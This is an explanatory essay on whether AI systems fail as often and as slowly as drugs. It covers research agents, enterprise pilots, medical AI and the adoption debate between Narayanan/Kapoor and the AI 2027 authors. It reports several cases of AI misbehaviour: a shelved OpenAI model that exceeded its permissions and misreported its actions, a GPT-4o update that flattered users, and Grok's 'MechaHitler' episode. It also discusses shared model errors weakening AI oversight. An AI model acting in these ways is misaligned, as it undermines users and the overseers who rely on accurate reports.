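AI-designed drugs go through the same trials as any other drug, so researchers can compare their success rates. AI systems themselves have no common series of tests. Developers don't register an attempt when they begin, and no single regulator approves or rejects the finished system. The available failure rates come from separate studies of individual steps, such as turning a research idea into results or moving a company's pilot project into everyday use.

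Few of the AI figures start from a known number of attempts and apply one standard of success, as a drug's likelihood of approval does. Many also mix systems that did not work with systems that worked but cost too much, did not suit their users, or lost their funding.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether promising research ideas still look promising after someone carries them out. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from a language model (the type of AI behind ChatGPT) as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, 24 from the model and 19 from people. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts then scored the papers without knowing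 whether the idea came from a person or the model.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas lost two points overall and the human ideas lost 0.6, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI ideas also ended up scoring below the human ones, but with only 43 projects, that gap could be due to chance.

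Much of the drop probably came from reviewers seeing weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs once the experiments had been run. Before that, some reviewers had scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. Six of the AI ideas had called for people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusion.

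Si and colleagues do not give a pass rate, but their scores suggest it was low. On their scale, a 6 means just good enough for a major AI conference, and both groups averaged well below that. They also describe eight randomly chosen projects in detail, of which the five from AI ideas scored between 2.3 and 5.0 and the three from human ideas between 3.0 and 5.3. Five projects are too few for a precise estimate. Even if 45% of AI ideas were good enough, all five would fall short about one time in 20.

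The early scores were also almost useless for choosing between ideas. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. If the true correlations are this low, generating thousands more ideas and picking the top-rated ones would help very little, just as screening more drugs helps little when the laboratory model is a poor predictor of what happens in patients. But each group had only about 20 ideas, so the true correlations could be considerably higher.

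Another 23 researchers joined the study but did not finish. One stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest stopped for personal reasons. Counting all 23 projects as failures would give a misleading failure rate of 35% before any review. Drug trials that stop for lack of patients distort failure rates in the same way.

This study is closer to a clinical trial than the other AI research described here, because it began with a known number of ideas, which were assigned at random. But it covered only ideas about prompting language models, and the ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

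### Research that AI agents carry out themselves

Newer AI systems, called agents, can suggest an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale, giving one a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

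The agents could do the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed most technical problems on their own, and started from ideas much like those of the human researchers. But they tested those ideas on small artificial or hand-assembled datasets and dropped any whose first results were weak. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

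AI reviewers had pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than running a better study. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if agents succeeded half the time, both projects would fail a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects will be slow. The team published the reviews and most of the records so that others could check its judgement.

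Some results are more favourable but harder to interpret. The developers of the agent AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop at another AI conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The number of submissions is public in this case, but Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can usually submit many cheaply produced papers and report only the accepted ones. A success rate calculated from such reports would be too high, just as a drug's record would look too good if its sponsor hid the failed trials.

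Conference acceptance is also a much less reliable test of whether an idea works than drug approval is of whether a drug works. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Agents do far better on tasks that a computer can score automatically, and they have beaten human experts at some of these, such as improving the training of a small language model. The two rejections are therefore weak evidence about how often AI fails at research with a clear numerical goal. Nobody knows how much of AI development is research of that kind.

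### Models that developers do not release

A finished model can fail its developer's own tests before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its permissions and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

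Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to become "lazy" when a task got difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions.

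This was a technical failure by OpenAI's account, since the company objected to the model's behaviour rather than its cost or likely sales. Outsiders cannot fully check that account.

One shelved model is not enough to calculate a failure rate, because developers do not publish how many models they train, test and drop. The Free Press Journal calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, but nobody outside the companies knows how rare such cases are.

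Shelving a model is also less final than rejecting a drug. OpenAI could train the same underlying model further and test it again, or build a later product on it. A drug company that changes its molecule to remove a side effect generally has a new drug, which must start again in Phase I. Even if developers published every decision not to release a model, some would be delays rather than failures.

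### The claim that 95% of company pilots fail

The best-known failure rate for AI comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025). NANDA grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops technology for AI agents. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, according to Mind the Product's *Why most AI products fail*. They concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Estrada's Fortune article *MIT report* (2025) changed this to a claim that 95% of pilots were failing.

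The 95% is not a failure rate for pilots. These are the figures behind it, which cover only AI tools built or customised for a particular business task:

| Stage | Share of all organisations | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated a tool | 60% | |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 33% |
| Put a tool into successful use | 5% | 25% |

The 95% failure rate includes the four-fifths of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, a quarter succeeded (Wiblin, 2026).

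The 25% figure is a better reading of the data than 5%, but not much more reliable. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations in the interviews, about ten ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. With three successes out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. MIT NANDA also acknowledges that sample sizes varied and that organisations may have defined success differently.

About 8% of the organisations that evaluated a tool went on to use one successfully (5% divided by 60%), and it is a coincidence that this is almost the same as BIO's likelihood of approval for drugs. Most of the organisations that dropped out after evaluating a tool never tried it, perhaps because of its price or because they had no use for it. By contrast, a drug that a company considers but decides not to test does not count as a failed programme.

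### What counted as a successful pilot

To count as successful, a tool had to have what users or executives considered a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that only paid for itself would count as unsuccessful. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, therefore objects that "unsuccessful" does not mean zero returns. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) reports that he also could not find where the 95% came from.

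Timing could also inflate the failure rate. Wiblin says the effect had to appear within six months. But MIT NANDA found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, compared with 90 days for the fastest medium-sized ones. If the six months began with the pilot, many projects at large companies would count as failures while still under way.

Another pair of numbers does not fit the 25%. MIT NANDA reports that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. If both were success rates for pilots, the overall rate would be between 33% and 67%, not 25%. Either "deployment" was a lower standard than success, or the two figures are shares of all deployments, which would explain why they add up to 100%.

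The researchers had an interest in the outcome too. Wiblin notes that all four work on AI agents, the technology they recommend as the solution. Their critics are not neutral either. Raynovich contrasts the study with his own firm's collection of more than 130 case studies, but he admits that the firm built it by looking for successes.

### Tools that work but do not fit

The reasons pilots stall matter more here than the exact rate. MIT NANDA asked people how often they met various obstacles, and they reported resistance to new tools most often, followed by concerns about model quality. But the researchers mainly blame tools that don't retain feedback or fit into existing work. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) puts more of the blame on companies that don't know how to use the tools.

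One lawyer's firm spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she could guide it towards what she needed. The vendor said its tool used the same underlying technology. A count of pilots might include the contract tool as a failure of AI, even though the lawyer used AI every day. General-purpose chatbots went from pilot to regular use about 83% of the time, according to MIT NANDA's figures, though under a looser standard of success.

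Other surveys give very different results because they measure different things. S&P Global found that companies abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots, according to Fortune. A company can abandon a pilot that works, for example to save money, and can keep one that achieves little. *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) cites a Wharton report in which 75% of enterprises already saw a positive return. A company with one profitable project and nine failures could be included in that 75%.

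### How many companies use AI at scale, and how many profit

The consulting firm McKinsey ran a much larger survey in May and June 2026. It drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion said their company was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

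The other 60% of large companies, some still running pilots and some yet to start, have not failed. A survey taken at one moment can make a technology look unsuccessful even if every project works. Suppose the number of companies starting an AI project doubles every year and every project reaches full scale after two years. Only a quarter of the companies that had started would be at full scale at any given time, because most would have started too recently. To measure a pass rate, researchers would have to follow the same projects until they ended.

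In the survey, about 37% of respondents said AI had contributed at least something to their organisation's operating profit, similar to the year before. Only about 6% met a stricter standard, attributing at least 5% of operating profit to AI and calling its effect significant. Both figures are based on respondents' own estimates and cover organisations rather than individual projects.

An AI system may work without producing a measurable profit. Four in five respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. About one in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, which can happen even when a system works. Tinkoff and colleagues attribute the gap between personal and company-wide benefits largely to companies adding AI to existing ways of working without redesigning them.

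### More code, but not as many more releases

Software development offers a more direct measure of how much of AI's benefit reaches the final product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. The most advanced tools, which work largely on their own, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by a cumulative 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan.

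Suppose developers make 100 commits per release without AI. With the most advanced tools, they would make 280 commits for 1.3 releases, or about 215 per release. Developers may save smaller changes when they use AI, or spend more time on projects they never meant to release, so the increase does not mean that half of the new code failed.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the parts of the work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. If writing code becomes much faster but someone still has to check it and decide when to release it, those steps limit output.

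Some of the additional software also found few users. The number of new apps in four major app marketplaces rose moderately, but total use did not. The apps may have worked well without offering much that people wanted. An approved drug can fail commercially in the same way, but it still counts as a success in the statistics.

### Medical AI

Most of the available figures on medical AI describe the quality of the research rather than the share of tools that work, even though medicine should be the easiest field in which to compare AI with drugs, since both can go through trials in patients.

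In the best-known example, researchers quickly built hundreds of models to diagnose COVID-19 or predict how patients would fare. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed them in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, first published in 2020 and later updated. The updated review covered 606 prognostic models, including new tests of existing models, and found that only 29 (5%) had a low risk of bias. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) examined 62 studies that used machine learning on chest scans and found no model ready for potential clinical use.

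The 5% measures the quality of the studies, so it isn't equivalent to a drug approval rate. A high risk of bias means the study was too weak for its results to be trusted, often because it included too few patients. Some of the other models might have worked, and some of the 29 might not have helped any patients. The models were also built in a hurry during an emergency, so they are a poor guide to medical AI in general.

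FDA clearance differs from drug approval because most medical devices can reach the American market by showing that they are similar enough to one already on sale. A cleared AI device may therefore never have undergone the kind of test in which most drugs fail. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that only six of the FDA's public summaries for 691 such devices reported data from a randomised trial.

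Hospitals also adopt tools without testing them thoroughly. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* that about 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients. The 65% includes hospitals that use only one model. It does not measure what share of the models researchers develop ever reach a hospital, which would be the closest equivalent to a drug's likelihood of approval.

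### How the figures compare with an approval rate

The table lists the main figures at each step. The only overall duration it gives for medical AI is three to five years, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Step | What enters | What counts as passing | Share that passes | Length of the test | Does it resemble an approval rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying out AI research ideas | 24 AI ideas | A score of 6 out of 10 | Not reported; the average was 3.4 | Up to 3 months | Yes in design, but without a published pass rate |
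| Research by AI agents | 2 research questions | Acceptance by the original authors | 0 of 2 | 6 days | Partly, but the sample is tiny |
| Releasing a model | Models that a developer trains and tests | The developer's own standards | Unknown | Not reported | No, because nobody outside knows how many enter |
| Company pilots | Organisations that pilot a custom AI tool | A marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit | About 25%, probably from about 10 organisations | 90 days to 9 months or more to reach full use | Partly, but it includes poor fit and unfinished projects |
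| Company profits | Organisations in McKinsey's survey | Any contribution to operating profit | 37% | No fixed period | No, because it does not follow projects |
| Software releases | Code from developers who use AI | A public release | No pass rate; commits rose 180% and releases 30% | No fixed period | No, because it compares amounts of output |
| COVID-19 prediction models | 606 prognostic models | A low risk of bias | 5% | No fixed period | No, because it measures the quality of studies |

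## Whether failure would delay AI as it delays drugs

Even a reliable failure rate for AI would not be enough to predict how long people will wait for a working system, because the wait also depends on how long each attempt takes, how many attempts run at once and how much work each failure wastes. AI differs from drugs on most of these factors, though some uses of AI are much closer to drugs than others.

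### The same failure rate with faster tests

Suppose that AI attempts succeed as rarely as drugs do, 7.9% of the time, and that one team makes one attempt at a time. The expected wait is the average length of an attempt divided by the chance of success. If an attempt takes four weeks on average, the wait is

4 / 0.079 ≈ 51 weeks,

or about a year. If each attempt needs a one-year field trial, the wait is

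1 / 0.079 ≈ 12.7 years.

A drug team with the same success rate would wait 61 years. The time multiplier is still higher for AI in this example, at 12.7 compared with 5.8 for drugs. This is because a failed AI attempt takes as long as a successful one, while most drugs fail early. If attempts are short, a high failure rate or a high multiplier doesn't necessarily mean a long delay.

Many projects would combine quick tests with slow ones. Suppose a four-week test rejects four candidates in five, and 39.5% of the rest pass a one-year field trial, so the overall success rate is still 7.9%. An average attempt then takes 14.4 weeks, and the expected wait for a success is 3.5 years. If the quick test rejects no candidates and the overall success rate stays the same, the expected wait is 13.6 years. Quick tests save time only if they reject candidates that would fail in the field, a condition that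 drug companies also struggle to meet with animal models.

Restarting can also take longer than testing. On average, the team can expect 11.7 failures before its first success. If it had to spend six months training a new model after each failure, its average wait with four-week attempts would be almost seven years instead of one.

### Drugs and AI on each quantity

| | Drugs | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
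| Length of an attempt | 4.8 years on average, by BIO's figures | Minutes to weeks if a computer can check the result, but months or years if the test needs patients, roads or workplaces |
| Pass rate | 7.9% from Phase I to approval | Unknown for most uses |
| Start rate | Depends on money, patients and new targets | Depends on computing power and, for field trials, on people willing to take part |
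| Restart cost | Up to 8.5 years if the team returns to discovery | Small if developers can adjust the same model, larger if they have to train a new one |
| Correlation of failures | High among drugs with the same wrong target | Probably high among models with similar training data or designs |
| Repair after release | A changed molecule generally starts again in Phase I | Often possible within days, though the changed system may need new tests |

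The table leaves out another advantage of AI, which is that one successful model can become available for many uses at once, at least where nobody requires a separate test for each. A general-purpose model can translate, write code and summarise documents without a separate development project for each task, whereas a drug approved for one disease needs new trial evidence for the next.

An AI developer can start to undo a mistake within days. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A drug company can also withdraw a harmful drug quickly, but it seldom has an earlier version to give patients instead. However, people had already used the faulty version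 of GPT-4o, and rolling back any AI system cannot undo harm it has already caused, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash.

### Faults that many models share

Making many attempts shortens the wait much less if they all fail for the same reason. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This happened more often between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

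The 33% is easy to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two students who had never met would tend to choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview anywhere, but in the simulation about 20% had none. The firms therefore did not give applicants twenty independent chances, although some of those without interviews were probably weak applicants whom any sensible ranking would put near the bottom.

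*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome gives every reasonable forecaster an error in the same direction.

None of these studies followed development projects, so they do not measure how strongly failed AI attempts are correlated. But they suggest that switching to another company's model is often a poor substitute for a new approach. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that loss and repetition in automated AI research will grow as developers add agents and computing power.

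### The case for a slow path to use

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing applications and adopting them. Methods can improve quickly while application development and adoption stay slow. They contrast self-driving cars, which safety limits held back for over two decades, with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Losing a game harms no one, so AlphaZero could play as many as its computers allowed.

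A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how an early test can mislead. The health software company Epic found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting the doctors' own diagnosis. This resembles a drug that works in mice and fails in Phase II, although removing a bad input from a program is much easier than finding a new drug target.

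Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that organisations can learn quickly from each other. Much of what employees know is not written down, and companies may not want to share sensitive data with AI developers. Each industry, and sometimes each company, may have to go through its own trial and error. But if they all start at about the same time, these efforts overlap, so a thousand companies that each need two years to adapt a tool will all finish after about two years.

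Some of the evidence concerns slow adoption rather than failure. Factories gained little from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. They had to experiment with layouts, but electric power already worked. Multiplying a lag like this by a drug's time multiplier would be a mistake, since most of the lag came after the technology had passed its technical tests.

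### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

Scott Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He had co-written *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. He argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. He writes that there were still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. General-purpose models had reached medicine without hospitals having to buy and install them.

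Narayanan and Kapoor object in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that such figures reveal little about how people use AI. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two surveys probably asked about different things, and neither figure shows whether patients did better. Alexander's point about speed still holds, because a new drug normally needs approval before doctors can prescribe it, whereas a chatbot can come into routine use before anyone has tested it properly.

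Alexander also disputes that real-world learning has a fixed speed limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so he attributes the two decades of work on self-driving cars to AI's inefficient use of data, which may improve. This is a good argument about how long learning takes, but more efficient learning would do less to shorten the time needed to prove that a car is safe. Examiners can give a teenager a short test because they know roughly how people who pass it go on to drive, but they have no such record for a new kind of driver.

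Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that an automated car causes fewer than one serious crash per million miles. The car would need to drive about three million miles without a serious crash, however quickly it learned. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day would take 300 days. A thousand cars would take 30 days, but if they had a dangerous fault, more people could be hurt before engineers noticed it.

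*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk, sets out where the two sides agree. Both expect AI to spread gradually until there is *strong AGI*, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top human experts, but faster and more cheaply. They think AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet might still sometimes fail to book a simple flight at the end of 2029. They also agree that AI might be useful where people can check its work, but still be unfit in 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability.

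AI 2027 predicts that automated AI research will lead to strong AGI, and three of its authors give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI would have to develop through contact with the real world, which would slow it down. They concede in their newsletter that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each generation builds a better one.

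### When a capability arrives and when people use it

Separating three events resolves some of the disagreement. A capability arrives when a system can do a task under suitable conditions. Approved use begins when the people responsible accept the system for that task, and routine use begins when relying on it becomes normal.

The gaps between these events can occur without any failure. ChatGPT's "thinking" models work through a problem at length before they answer. Nearly a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Their use rose sharply once GPT-5 began to choose the type of model automatically. The capability already existed, and a change to the product removed much of the delay in its use.

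### Software and mathematics

Alexander's side has the stronger case in software and mathematics, because many attempts need no field trial. A computer can run a program against a set of tests or check each step of a formal proof, and a failed attempt harms nobody. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research immediately, without first getting a regulator's approval or persuading a customer.

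Failure can be cheap in AI. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in the newsletter that Google had not said how many tries the agents needed, and that the "single prompt" behind the project was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the code, so nobody outside the company could check whether the agents had copied an existing system. But even if each run cost the same and only 7.9% succeeded, a success would cost about $12,000, which is less than a drug company would spend on a single trial. That figure excludes the work of writing the prompt.

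A program can pass a test without being useful, as the gap between extra code and extra releases showed. Someone also has to judge whether a formal proof establishes what mathematicians wanted to know. Complete records of attempts, including failed runs and human corrections, would help settle how much these judgments matter. A delay like the one in drug development would look very unlikely if agents regularly finished new kinds of software that stayed in use without human repairs. But if most projects needed months of correction by experienced programmers, the quick tests would leave out much of the work.

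### Office work

For office work, much depends on whether a person checks the result. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, and an AI system gets it right 90% of the time. If an employee can check the result in five minutes and redoes the task when it is wrong, the average time falls to

5 + 0.1 × 30 = 8 minutes.

If nobody checks the work of a system that is right 90% of the time, one result in ten goes out wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) says that a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant but is unacceptable for a system that works alone, and it attributes the wide use of coding assistants to human review.

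Their tests suggest that unsupervised use will take longer. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research and simulated customer service tasks, running each task five times. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, and many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. However, the newest models broke fewer rules and were better at judging their own chances of success.

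The customer service results rest on only 26 tasks, and the researchers used one set of supporting software for each of the two benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor also co-wrote the paper. Still, the results fit the joint statement's prediction that AI may do well on benchmarks but fail at mundane tasks.

Unlike an abandoned drug, an AI system that still needs checking can save time while developers improve it. Any lag in office work is therefore more likely to mean years of partial use than years of no use. Alexander's view would gain support if companies began to remove human checks and error rates stayed low. Narayanan and Kapoor's would if reliability stayed flat through several more generations of models, or if companies that removed the checks had to bring them back.

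### Clinical and other safety-critical use

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for uses of AI in which a mistake can injure someone. Such uses could plausibly be delayed as drugs are, because the decisive tests involve people and developers cannot always repair the harm. Alexander concedes that AI faces more barriers in industrial uses, especially those that require new robots or refitted factories, but he thinks these barriers can be overcome.

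Even in medicine, some AI tools take longer to test than others. Suppose a trial of a sepsis tool needs 2,000 cases and a typical hospital sees 500 a year. The trial would take four years at one hospital but about ten weeks at 20, because doctors learn within days whether a patient had sepsis. A tool that looks for early signs of cancer might need five years of follow-up to show that it saves lives, and adding hospitals would not shorten that. Repeating a failed trial would therefore delay the cancer tool far more than a sepsis tool tested at 20 hospitals.

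Some failed AI models would also be quicker to replace than failed drugs. Developers can often test a corrected model on stored patient records in days, and run it alongside doctors without letting it affect treatment. The model can therefore pass several checks before it is used in patients' care again. The time saved depends on how well those checks predict results in hospitals, and Epic's tool shows that they may not predict them well.

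The most useful study would follow a group of medical AI tools from their first hospital test until each one succeeds or its developer gives up. It would provide the pass rate and the length of an attempt, which are still missing. A delay like that for drugs would seem less likely if results on stored records reliably matched results in patients and regulators accepted corrected versions without a full new trial. It would seem more likely if tools kept failing in new hospitals for reasons that earlier tests had missed.

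### Showing that a highly capable system is safe

Assurance means gathering enough evidence to justify trusting a system. For a highly capable AI system, this could take longer than a clinical trial, because the worst failures may be rare and there is no agreed test to pass. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses, they need about 300,000. Computers can run many trials in parallel, so the number of trials alone need not make testing take years.

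Aviation has much stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that by flying alone would take about three billion hours, so engineers also analyse how a system can fail. This analysis is harder for AI models because engineers understand their inner workings much less well.

A trial also provides little evidence about situations it leaves out. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot went wrong in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected users to talk to it for so long. Running the same short conversations many more times would not have revealed the problem. Both sides of the debate agree that, on the current trajectory, AI systems will often behave in unintended ways that evaluations miss.

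Using AI to check AI would save time, but shared errors make the checks less dependable. Suppose two models each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If they miss them independently, 1% of the faults get past both. If the second model misses half of the faults the first misses, 5% get past both. Adding a third and fourth model that miss the same faults would help little, just as testing more drugs on the wrong target does not produce a treatment.

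Slow assurance does not necessarily delay the capability. A cautious company might hold back a model that fell short in safety tests, but a less cautious one might release a similar model. Alexander gives the example of Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. Its developer took it offline briefly, and millions of people kept using it after it returned. If developers release systems without waiting for good evidence, the public will have the capability without delay, but assurance will come later, if at all.

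Researchers could measure how good the tests are by secretly planting faults in models and counting how many of the faults independent evaluators find. They could also check whether earlier tests predicted the problems that appear after release. A long delay would be less likely if evaluators found nearly all the planted faults, including kinds they had never seen. But if each generation of models kept producing serious failures that no test had predicted, developers might have to rethink their tests after every failure, and the delay could then be longer than the drug comparison suggests.
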